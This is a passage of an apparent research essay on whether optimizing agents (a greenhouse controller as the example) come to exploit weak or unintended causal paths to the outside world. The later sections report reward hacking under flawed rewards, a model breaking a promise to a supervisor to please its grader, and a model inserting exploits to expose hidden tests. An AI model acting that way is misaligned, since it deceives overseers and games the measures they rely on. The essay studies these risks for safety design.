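The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Since the grid and the crop compete for money, the plans with the biggest outside gains may also grow the crop worst. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for such dependence. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selection still improves the goal without limit. But in a heavy-tailed example where large discrepancies go with low values of the goal, selection drives the goal to its minimum,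 and does so faster when the tail is lighter. Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error is normally distributed for middling values of V and zero for all others. Very high totals then come almost entirely from middling plans with large positive errors, so strong selection leaves V at its average.

### Planners that don't draw plans at random

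The model's most serious weakness is that it compares only complete plans. In the normal case, the grid stays unused because its gain is small next to the differences between growing plans. But a planner can choose the best schedule for heat and water first, then compare that schedule with and without a secure grid. Everything else is then equal, so a gain of 0.001 decides the choice. The 3,450 bits of safety disappear because one comparison replaces the whole search. Outages are so rare that detecting the difference by simulation would take a great many seasons, but a planner that understands the grid can calculate it by multiplying 0.002 by 0.5.

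Bits are also a poor measure of effort. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* uses them to measure how small a target an optimizer hits within the space of possible outcomes. Hitting a one-in-a-million target counts as 20 bits whether the optimizer tried a million plans or reasoned its way there in ten steps. Even when an optimizer picks the best of n random draws, log₂ n only approximates the number of bits. A common formula for the KL divergence between the best of n and the base distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 18.5 bits for a million candidates. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be very different from this. For instance, if the same few plans keep turning up, extra draws add hardly any selection.

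Training selects repeatedly, unlike a single draw. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) relates standard learning rules, in the limit of very small steps, to the *replicator dynamics*, an equation from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that do better than average become more common. Under this equation, the odds of using the grid grow by a factor of exp(gt) over t units of training. With p = g = 0.001, the odds become even at t ≈ 6,900, whatever the distribution of ordinary yields. Thousands of small rounds of selection are routine in training, while drawing 10¹⁰⁴⁰ plans at once is impossible.

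Use of the grid could spread in training even if it didn't help the controller. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small simulation in which reinforcement learning rewarded the quality of actions and ignored another trait. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. If the best growers in the training data also happened to lobby the electricity company, the controller might learn to lobby too. In the simulation, however, the trait couldn't spread when no sampled action showed it. A designer who keeps p at exactly zero therefore has a much stronger guarantee than one who makes it very small.

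Keeping p small is hard because it can rise as the controller learns about the grid. Domaining has the same weakness. Each doubling of p removes one bit from the margin, so a rise from one plan in a million to one in ten removes nearly 17 bits, even if the greenhouse, the path and the number of candidates stay the same.

The model also leaves out the drawbacks of using the grid, which can reverse its result. If using the grid adds 0.001 to a plan's score but its drawbacks subtract 0.01, grid plans in the uniform case can score at most 0.991. Among a thousand candidates, at least one ordinary plan will almost certainly score higher, so a stronger search makes the controller *less* likely to use the grid. This holds only while every grid plan has substantial drawbacks. If one grid plan in a thousand has almost none, the search will favour the grid after about a billion candidates instead of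 a million, which adds 10 bits to the margin.

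## Can the strength of a path be measured, and does it stay fixed?

All the margins calculated so far assume numbers for the path, such as the 0.001 that a secure grid is worth. A designer can rely on these margins only if there is a way to measure those numbers and the controller can't raise them later.

### Measures that disagree

The most familiar measure of a path is the *average causal effect*, the difference in the average outcome between setting a variable to one value and setting it to another. Preventing an outage instead of forcing one raises the expected yield by 0.5. But this measure can miss a strong influence completely. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an output that depends only on whether two random inputs differ.

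A greenhouse version would have two power lines. Each season, the electricity company supplies one line at random, and an automatic switch connects the greenhouse to one line at random. The controller can see the switch but not move it. If the two choices match, the greenhouse has power and the yield is 0.9. Otherwise the yield is 0.4. On average the company's choice makes no difference, since either line gives power half the time. But if the controller could tell the company which line to supply, the greenhouse would always have power.

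A designer can make the same mistake with path strength (δ) by calculating it with the outside variable fixed at one value at a time. Supplying line A every season leaves the probability of having power at 0.5, and so does supplying line B every season. The largest shift comes from matching the supplied line to the switch, which raises the probability to 1. So δ is 0.5, but only if it counts settings that depend on circumstances, like those the hypothetical wizard could choose.

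Janzing and his co-authors propose a measure that does detect this case. They treat each arrow in a causal diagram as a wire, imagine cutting it, and feed the loose end random values that have the same frequencies as the real ones but are independent of everything else. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut. For the two power lines, it is 1 bit. When a diagram has only one arrow, its strength equals the *mutual information* between cause and effect, which is the average number of bits that observing the cause reveals about the effect.

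*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that the measure describes the connection, not the origin of the influence that passes along it. That suits the greenhouse example, because an outage chills the crop equally whether a storm or the controller caused it.

The difficulty is with paths that are rarely used. Suppose a nearby factory has a pipe that could bring waste heat to the greenhouse, behind a valve that is open in one season in a million. The yield is 1 with the heat and 0.9 without it. Observing the valve gives about 0.00002 bits of information on average, a thousandth as much as observing the grid. Yet the yield rises by 0.1 whenever the valve is open, so a controller that could open it would gain a hundred times what it would gain from a secure grid.

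| Outside variable | Average causal effect on yield | Strength by cutting the arrow | δ, counting improvements | Gain from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with an outage in one season in 500 | 0.5 | 0.021 bits | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Choice between two power lines | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Heat valve, open in one season in a million | 0.1 | 0.00002 bits | 0.999999 | 0.1 |

Only δ is an upper limit on the gain in every row.

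Janzing and colleagues are aware of the problem with rare inputs. They distinguish the influence a variable actually has, which mutual information measures, from the influence it could have, which *channel capacity* measures. Channel capacity is the most information the wire could carry if someone chose the inputs for that purpose. The valve has a capacity of 1 bit. They prefer mutual information because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. That choice is sensible for describing how a system normally behaves, but mutual information gives almost no weight to the settings an optimizer would look for.

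Other measures, such as share of variance, err in the opposite direction. Suppose weather and ordinary mistakes give the yield a standard deviation of 0.02. Outages then account for about 55% of the total variance, because variance squares each departure from the average and an outage causes a very large one. A designer who ranked influences by share of variance would put the grid first, although controlling the grid is worth only 0.001.

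Measuring arrows one at a time can also mislead. Janzing and colleagues note that a set of arrows can have positive strength even when each arrow alone has none. Imagine that the heating follows the majority of three weather services, which always agree. Cutting off any one of them changes nothing, because the other two outvote the false signal, but cutting off two changes the heating. An audit of single arrows would give each service a strength of zero, even though a controller that could corrupt two of them would decide the greenhouse's temperature.

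*Transfer entropy*, which is calculated from records over time, can also miss a strong influence. It measures how much the grid's past helps to predict the greenhouse beyond what the greenhouse's own past already predicts. If two systems copy each other exactly at every step, each can be predicted from its own past alone, so the transfer entropy is zero even though each completely determines the other.

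### Why distance weakens a path

For a remote outside variable, δ is hard to measure directly, but a designer may be able to bound it from the links in between. Say that a link passes on at most 0.1 if no change at its start can shift the distribution at its end by more than 0.1 in total variation distance. Suppose that the price of rapeseed affects what the neighbouring farmer sows, that the neighbour's crop affects how many whitefly reach the greenhouse, and that whitefly affect the yield. If each of these three links passes on at most 0.1, the price can shift the distribution of yields by at most

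0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

To see why, we can pair each season under the old price with one under the new price. Since the price shifts the distribution of the neighbour's crop by at most 0.1, we can choose the pairs so that the crop is the same in at least 90% of them. In those pairs, the price has no further effect. In the other pairs, the different crop shifts the distribution of whitefly by at most 0.1. The overall shift in whitefly is therefore at most 0.01, and repeating the step for the last link gives at most 0.001. Mathematicians call this shrinking *contraction*.

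The argument assumes that the chain is the only route. If the price of rapeseed also affected the price of heating oil, that second route would add its own effect. Each link's figure must also be a worst case, and a link that passes on everything provides no contraction. The link from the grid to the greenhouse passes on almost everything, because a forced outage always ruins the season, so a chain that runs through the grid is weak only if its earlier links are weak.

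Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, prove a related result for whole networks, with wireless communication, epidemics and traffic as examples. Each part of the network has its own state and its own controller. Its next state depends only on its own action and on the present states of itself and its immediate neighbours. Future rewards count less by a *discount factor* γ per step, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Suppose every controller acts only on the state of its own part. Then changing everything more than κ links away, in any way whatever, changes a controller's expected total reward by at most a share

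γ^(κ+1)

of the largest possible total. The proof needs no assumption about how strong the links are. An effect crosses at most one link per step, so by the time a distant change arrives, the discount has shrunk the rewards that it could still alter.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, everything more than 50 links away matters by less than 0.5% of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, it could matter by as much as 60%. So the protection comes from the controller's discounting, and distance only determines how long the effect takes to arrive. Discounting would provide little protection in the case of a greenhouse, because a disturbance on a power grid can cross a region in seconds. Each step would have to last a fraction of a second, and a controller that gives weight to a harvest months away has a discount factor extremely close to 1 over so short a step.

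*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) covers the case without any discount. Influence then does not always decay with distance, but the paper shows that it does if the links are weak enough. It measures a link by its path strength over a single step, which is the largest shift, in total variation distance, that one part's present state can cause in another part's next state. If, for every part, the strengths of all the links leading into it add up to at most some ρ below 1, the influence of distant parts shrinks by a factor of ρ with each link.

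The sum has to include the influence of each part on itself, which makes the condition much stricter than it sounds. If a living crop has a probability of 0.001 of dying on a given day, and a dead crop stays dead, the greenhouse's influence on itself is 0.999, so its links to the outside must total less than 0.001. Even then, ρ is so close to 1 that influence barely decays. A grower who replants every season can count time in seasons instead of days. This season's crop then has no influence on the next one, so the condition leaves far more room for outside links.

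Qu and colleagues also tested randomly generated networks and found that influence decayed with distance in most of them. That is weak evidence about power grids, since engineers build grids to carry effects over long distances.

All these results depend on the assumption that controllers act locally. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) relaxes it a little, with a proof that covers controllers that also use their neighbours' states. An internet connection would break the assumption altogether, because it would make a substation 300 kilometres away a neighbour.

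### Planning without the outside world

Engineers who design controllers often want to leave the outside world out of the model altogether. *Influence-based abstraction*, the method behind the rover that predicts only whether a satellite will send it a route, comes close to this. If the predictions are exact, the controller loses nothing. If they are not, the bound that Congeduti and colleagues proved on the loss is, in full,

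2 × h² × |R| × (the largest prediction error),

where h is the number of steps and |R| is the largest reward in one step. They measure the error as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

If each of the season's 150 days is worth at most 1/150, the factor in front of the error is 300. With a daily outage risk of about 0.0000133, a controller that assumed outages never happen would have an error of 0.000027 and would lose at most 0.008 of the yield. The bound uses the largest error after any possible history, so it supports leaving the grid out only if the outage risk stays this low whatever has happened before. If one outage raised the chance of another the next day to one half, the error on that day would be 1 and the bound would be 300, which doesn't limit the loss because the yield can't exceed 1.

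The proof assumes that the controller can observe its whole local model and that everybody else follows a fixed policy. A fixed policy can respond to what has happened and can even include learning, so the second assumption is weaker than it sounds. The practical obstacle is getting enough data, because a version of the bound that uses samples instead of the true probabilities requires a minimum number of samples for every possible local history. If each day either has an outage or doesn't, a 150-day season has 2¹⁵⁰ possible histories, or about 10⁴⁵.

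Even an excellent bound of this kind wouldn't limit the controller's effect on the grid, just as the bound on its gain wouldn't, and better predictions could make that effect worse. In one of the paper's experiments, a traffic light controls one of four intersections and has to predict the cars arriving from two directions. Some of the cars it releases come back later through the other intersections, so an accurate prediction has to take the light's past actions into account. Similarly, a greenhouse controller with an equally good predictor could learn which patterns of lamp use tend to come before an outage and which tend to prevent one. Its local model would then capture the path through the grid without representing the grid itself.

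The training data might not reveal this in advance. Congeduti and colleagues collected their data while the local agent acted at random, then used the resulting predictor to compute an optimal policy. A random policy almost never produces a particular pattern of twenty lamp settings, so the predictor's errors on that pattern would hardly affect its average score, even though an optimized policy might use the pattern every night.

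### What trials can certify

Suppose a designer tries to establish by testing that an outside event is rare. If the event has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in N trials is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this equal to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is about

3/N.

To certify that an event has a probability below one in a million, the designer needs about three million trials in which it never occurs. Ten thousand greenhouses with one season a year would take 300 years to provide them. Confirming that the probability of an outage is no higher than 0.002 would take 1,500 seasons without one. A single outage in N seasons would raise the upper limit on that probability from 3/N to about 4.7/N. The seasons also have to be independent, which is doubtful if the greenhouses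 share a grid, because one storm can affect all of them.

A simulator can run three million seasons overnight, but it contains only the paths its designers put into it.

Trials also cover only the outside settings that happened to occur. After three million seasons with the heat valve shut, a designer could conclude that the valve opens by itself in fewer than one season in a million, but would have no record of the yield with the valve open. Janzing and colleagues point out that nobody can learn from observation alone the effect of a value that never occurs, even with a correct causal diagram. Their own method for estimating an arrow's strength has this limit. The designer would fit a model of how the yield depends on the grid and everything else, shuffle the grid's record among the seasons, and compare the recomputed yields with the real ones. If the record contains no outage, shuffling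 it changes nothing, and the estimated strength is zero.

An agent chooses its own settings, so the designer would have to force each setting and test it. Twenty switches in a substation have 2²⁰ combinations of settings, about a million. Certifying each combination to one in a million would take three trillion trials in total. Rules that depend on circumstances, like matching the power line to the switch, would multiply that number again.

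For these reasons, a limit on the worst case usually has to come from engineering rather than statistics. A fuse limits the current into the greenhouse whatever happens on the grid, and a three-day battery makes any shorter outage harmless, so there is no need to list everything that might happen at the substation.

Running more trials also won't measure a path that nobody has listed. Janzing and his co-authors assume that no hidden variable influences two or more of the variables in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues say that their tests require the causal relationships to be known. They add that this is less of a problem than it seems, because the relationships often follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. Those choices determine the wiring between the controller and its valves, but not the causal relationships that involve the water supply, the neighbours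 or the council.

### Weak links in the long run

Even a correct measurement of a path's strength stays accurate only for a limited time, for a reason that economists have studied. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) analysed *nearly decomposable* systems, which have strong links within each part and weak links between parts. They showed that the short-run behaviour of such a system can be separated from its long-run behaviour, and that this justifies ignoring the weak links when studying a single part.

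Their example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has the same temperature.

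If two unheated greenhouses share a wall and the temperature difference between them falls by 0.1% an hour, 99% of the difference remains after ten hours. Over that period, one can predict the temperature in one greenhouse while ignoring the other. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, only 37% of the difference remains, and by the end of a 150-day season, less than 3% does. Better insulation would only delay this, with half the leak taking twice as long to have the same effect.

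A weak link therefore matters little over a period much shorter than the time the link takes to have an effect, but it can matter a great deal over a much longer one. That time also depends on whether anything undoes the effect. For example, a heater that restores the right temperature every night stops the effect of a leak from building up.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later worked out how accurate the approximation is for systems that involve chance. The error depends on the maximum coupling between parts and on properties of the parts themselves. The results on influence and on networks also depend on worst cases.

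The theory helps designers because it shows that, in the long run, each part depends on the others only through a few totals or averages. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the building's temperatures. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* describes how to build this smaller model. A greenhouse designer might watch the region's spare generating capacity, water pressure and gas price instead of every pump and power station. This works as long as the links keep their measured strengths.

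A leak acts all the time, but some paths are shut nearly always and wide open occasionally. Suppose that on one day in 10,000, while engineers replace its firewall, anyone can reach the substation's control system. The probability of at least one such day in N days is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

This is about 1.5% over a 150-day season, 63% over 10,000 days (27 years), and 95% over 30,000 days, by the same arithmetic as the 3/N rule. If ten thousand greenhouses each had their own substation, an average of one substation would be open each day.

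The past record gives little warning of such days. *A combinatorial approach to nearly uncoupled Markov chains. I* deals with random systems that have two or more groups of states and very rarely move between groups. These systems behave almost constantly for long periods and then change suddenly and drastically. We would therefore expect years of quiet whether or not a system had a second, very different way of behaving.

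Rare openings also weaken a margin that comes from the yield lost through interference. Breaking into the substation might use up 0.01 of the yield on an ordinary day and only 0.0002 on a day when the firewall is down. Because such days are rare, the average loss is almost exactly 0.01, well above the gain of 0.001. But a controller that checks once a day and acts only when the firewall is down loses just 0.0002, which is less than the gain. The comparison therefore has to use the lowest loss (c) that the agent could find by waiting, just as it has to use the highest gain (g). A controller that cares about only a single season can wait at most 150 days, so the short horizon also helps here by limiting its chances of finding an opening.

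### Paths that an agent can strengthen

Ando and Simon's walls stay where they are. A capable agent could put in a door.

The simplest way to strengthen a path is to shorten it. In the chain from rapeseed to whitefly, the price can shift the distribution of yields by at most 0.001. A controller that persuades the neighbour to sow something else skips the first link and can have an influence of up to 0.01. If it pays somebody to set traps along the fence, only the last link remains, and the limit is 0.1. That limit is a hundred times what the designer calculated, even though the links themselves haven't changed.

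An agent can also use the same path repeatedly, while a designer who calls the path weak is considering a single use. If one message to the electricity company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the greenhouse onto a protected line, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent messages succeeds is about 63%.

Finally, an agent can create a path that doesn't yet exist. Suppose no pipe connects the factory to the greenhouse. The path strength is exactly zero, and a causal diagram of the greenhouse would correctly have no arrow from the factory's waste heat to the indoor climate. If laying a pipe uses 0.03 of the season's yield and the heat then adds 0.09, the controller gains 0.06 by having one laid. That is sixty times the value of a secure grid, and no measurement could have detected the path beforehand, because the domain was closed until the pipe was laid. The theorems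 about resource-gathering agents suggest that a maximizer will often seek money and materials for purposes like this.

People strengthen paths as well, usually for good reasons. A grower who replaces gas heaters with electric ones makes the crop more dependent on the grid. If an outage then cuts the yield from 0.9 to 0 rather than to 0.4, the value of securing the grid rises from 0.001 to 0.0018, although outages are no more frequent. The controller might even recommend the new heaters because they save money.

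Everitt and colleagues remark that causal diagrams struggle with changing relationships, and that limitation matters most here. A partial remedy is to draw the connection as a variable. The greenhouse diagram would gain a node for "pipe or no pipe", with an arrow from the controller's decision and an arrow to the indoor climate. The usual test would then show a path from the decision through the pipe to the yield, and so a possible control incentive on the pipe before anybody has laid it. But the designer has to think of the pipe first, and there is no obvious end to the list of things a capable agent might build.

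This gives the strict view a stronger argument than the one from vanishingly small gains. A defender of weak paths can dismiss a gain of 0.001, but has to take seriously an agent that turns a path worth 0.001 into one worth 0.1. The defender can reply that building also takes time and resources. A pipe that needs two years of planning is worthless to a controller that cares only about this season's yield, and a controller with no budget can't commission it. These restrictions protect the greenhouse only if the agent can't remove them. A fuse offers little protection if the controller can ask a technician to replace it, and neither does a spending limit if the controller can persuade the owner to raise it.

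A margin therefore holds only if we calculate it for a worst case that includes everything the agent could build, reach or wait for. This means calculating δ from the shortest chain the agent could arrange, rather than the one that exists today, and c from the least resource-intensive method it could find within its horizon.

One such worst case can be calculated without listing the paths. Whatever an agent builds, it can't gain more than the difference between the highest possible utility and the utility it already expects. For the greenhouse controller, this is 1 − 0.899 = 0.101, which is large enough that a waste-heat pipe could be worth building. If the designer counts every yield above 0.9 as 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.001, and no pipe, cable or contract can be worth more than that to the controller. The possible gain from interference can then grow only if the controller's expected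 yield falls. If the grid deteriorated until one season in ten had a serious outage, the expected yield would drop to 0.85, and control of the grid would be worth 0.05.

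## What experiments show about optimizers and unintended paths

A worst-case margin assumes that the controller will find every path within its reach and use any that brings a net gain. Real optimizers may do neither. Experiments can test how often they find and use such paths, and whether more optimization leads them to use weaker ones.

### Circuits that drew on their surroundings

The oldest experiments, which evolved electronic circuits instead of training agents, show the faintest unintended paths. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes evolving a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip, with no clock or external parts for timing the tones. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to. Thompson started with 50 random strings,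 loaded each onto the real chip and measured how well it separated the tones. A program then bred 50 new strings from the better ones, with a few random mutations, and the process was repeated for 5,000 generations. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as possible at constant values without spoiling the result. That left 32 working cells, some of which had no wired route to the output. These cells must have affected the others in another way, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. A causal diagram based on the chip's wiring would have omitted this influence.

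Holding one of these unconnected cells constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Doing the same to any of the others had a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. For some cells, the effect was too small for Thompson's automatic tests to detect, although holding all of those cells constant together caused a noticeable loss. The tests used during evolution were shorter, so selection could hardly have favoured each of those cells for its own contribution. The circuit may have come to depend on them as a group, or by accident. An optimized system can therefore rely on a very weak path, but it is less clear that selection favoured the path for what it added.

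Thompson also moved the final circuits to a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but it adapted to the new physical details and performed perfectly again after another 100 generations, a small fraction of the original search.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal of its own, using ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits did not oscillate but used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. They scored well because those signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling. Other evolved circuits worked only with an oscilloscope attached, and some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron nearby.

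Radio waves from a computer are physically faint, but this path had a strong effect on the goal because the amplified signal earned the score. Physical faintness is therefore a poor guide to path strength (δ). The radio also appeared where the search had failed to find a working oscillator, so the outside path replaced a difficult solution rather than slightly improving a good one. The greenhouse controller, by contrast, already has a good solution, since its expected yield is 0.899 without touching the grid.

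Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because the experimenter has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect a simulated circuit. Neither experiment measured whether circuits relied more on unintended paths as evolution continued.

### A short-sighted learner with an outer loop

Machine-learning researchers have varied the amount of optimization directly, though with much stronger causal paths. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish whether an incentive exists from how it affects a learner. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that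 way. A designer who can't remove an incentive might still hope to hide it, for instance by training the learner only on immediate rewards.

Krueger and colleagues tested this in a small game in which an agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards should always defect, and with ordinary training the agents almost always did.

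The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but the learners now often cooperated. Cooperation was more common in larger populations (of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and when the outer loop replaced learners more often. This is fairly direct evidence that more selection leads to more use of an unintended path. However, the path was far from weak, since cooperating returned twice as much reward as it gave up.

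A similar outer loop could undo the protection the greenhouse gets from a short horizon. Suppose a company runs many controllers, each trained to care about only one season, and copies the highest-yielding ones every year. A controller that permanently secured its grid last year will have a slightly higher expected yield this year, so the company is more likely to copy it. Selection then favours controllers that invest in future seasons, although none is supposed to value those seasons.

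Krueger and colleagues partly remedied this by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited another. Cooperation fell nearly to its normal level in most cases, but with ten learners and replacement after every step, it still occurred as much as 20% of the time.

The remedy didn't work in a simulated news service, where a recommender could raise its accuracy either by predicting readers' clicks better or by changing the readers. Showing a type of article increased readers' interest in it, and readers who disliked the recommendations used the service less. The outer loop improved accuracy but also made the readership change faster. This speedup occurred only with recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

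### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a similar effect of capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on a total of nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, Covid policy and insulin treatment, and in an Atari game. They also scored each agent on the true goal. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, but in some tests they varied the length of training, the precision of actions or the quality of observations.

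In one traffic task, the true goal included short journeys, but the agent's reward used average speed instead of journey time. Small networks let their car merge onto a motorway, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This kept its passengers from continuing their journey but raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down.

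Performance on the true goal fell as networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of these cases the drop was abrupt. It did not fall for the other four. In one version of the Atari game, larger networks even did better on the true goal, because flying more skilfully improved both the flawed reward and the true score.

One of the harmful traffic rewards was itself a local goal, since it measured speed only near the merge. The agent failed by ignoring harm outside that area, which is different from seeking control of the outside world. A greenhouse controller could likewise damage the grid without trying to gain anything from it.

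In the same study, rewards that correlated highly with the true goal produced no reward hacking (the exploitation of a flawed reward), while those with a negative correlation produced the most. This could mean that agents exploit small flaws less, but the study compared different tasks and rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a flaw's size. Moderate correlation wasn't enough for safety, because most of the harmful rewards correlated positively with the goal.

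Abrupt changes make it hard to find a safe level of capability by gradual testing. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector they tested performed close to chance or worse on at least one of five tasks.

### How much search a rare action needs

An agent can exploit a path only after finding it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) varied how rare an action was and how much reinforcement learning they used. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. In the main setting, after two failures with the key, switching to the hammer raises the chance of success on a final attempt from about 35% to 57%.

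The researchers controlled how often the models' original training data showed this switch, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. They then rewarded the models for solving puzzles. Given about 100,000 attempts, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch when the data showed it most often. None of 90 runs did when the data showed it once in 232 decisions or less often. Training instead reduced the probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

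Raising the search budget to four to eight times the original led 15 of 20 runs to learn the switch when its rarity was one in 232. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned. Within this range, the search needed therefore grows almost in proportion to the switch's rarity, much as it does in the model of choosing the best of n plans.

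However, the number of attempts was a poor measure of search. The training compares attempts at the same problem in groups, and a run can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. Runs had a 50% chance of learning the switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned it with groups of four, but only one of ten did with groups of 256.

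The experiment also suggests that an agent can learn to do things it never tried in training. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to that tool for that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. Training on other obstacles had taught it a general habit of switching. Similarly, even if a designer excluded every plan involving the grid from training, a controller rewarded for arranging extra water could still learn a habit of securing outside supplies.

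Such habits may spread more easily when training covers many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward. In the toy model, more diverse training can compensate for a lower initial probability of such reasoning. Each tenfold fall in that probability requires diversity to grow by a roughly constant factor. On this reasoning, a controller trained only to grow tomatoes would be less likely to learn general strategies for gaining control than one trained for a thousand industries.

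Besides its small simulation of unrewarded traits, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked a language model's internal features over 20 training steps on math problems. The reward depended only on correct answers, but the Price equation, which relates changes in a trait to its correlation with success, accurately accounted for changes in the features. Nobody has shown that these features were related to seeking outside control.

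### Willingness to use a known path

An agent that knows about a path may still decline to use it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores a model's output during training. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

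Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but had a reason to use it. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

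Four versions from this run also took 14 coding tests in which the preferences concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set these other authorities against each other, training had a much smaller effect. In a separate experiment on two models, prior training that had taught them to cheat on coding tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

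This is the best recent evidence that more optimization can make a model more willing to use an unintended path. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it comes mainly from one training run and short tasks. The path was also strong, since a model that cares about its grader's approval gains a lot by following the grader's preferences. A model's willingness to break a promise for full marks is weak evidence of what it would do for an extra thousandth of a mark.

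Models also cheat when nobody has told them what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

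A cheating rate depends on how often a model notices a chance to cheat and how often it then takes it. A model that cheats in 1% of runs may have overlooked the opportunity in the other 99%, or noticed it and declined. The low rate offers little reassurance about a more capable successor unless the model was declining and the successor's training preserves that reluctance. In either case, the rate reveals little about weak paths, because tests of cheating usually leave a strong path open, where cheating can turn a failed task into an apparent success.

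### Varying strength and search together

No experiment appears to have systematically varied both the strength of an unintended path and the effort spent on search. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied search and rarity, but kept the payoff the same and studied an action that they wanted the model to learn. Krueger and colleagues came close with their news service, where they varied how quickly recommendations affected the readership and compared training with and without the outer loop. Their main result held as long as the mix of readers changed faster than individual readers' interests. They suggest that if interests change too abruptly, the recommender has to relearn its task and gains less from influencing readers. A stronger effect on the outside world may therefore be harder to exploit. Krueger and colleagues didn't test how much search it takes before a weak path is used.

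A simulated greenhouse could settle the matter. The experimenter would set the value of a secure grid at 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 by changing the frequency or severity of outages. The actions needed to secure the grid would stay the same, so that a weaker path would not also be harder to find. At each value, controllers would search with five levels of effort, each ten times the last. The zero setting would show how often controllers interfere by accident or because of how they break ties. The experimenter would count interference from the grid's records, since the effect of interference on yields might be too small to see.

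To show whether controllers that don't use the path failed to find it or found it and left it unused, half would know how to secure the grid and what doing so was worth, while the rest would have to discover both. If only the informed controllers used the path, the others had failed to find it. The informed controllers should learn about the path from training documents, as in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, because some models treat an obvious conflict in a prompt as a test and change their answers.

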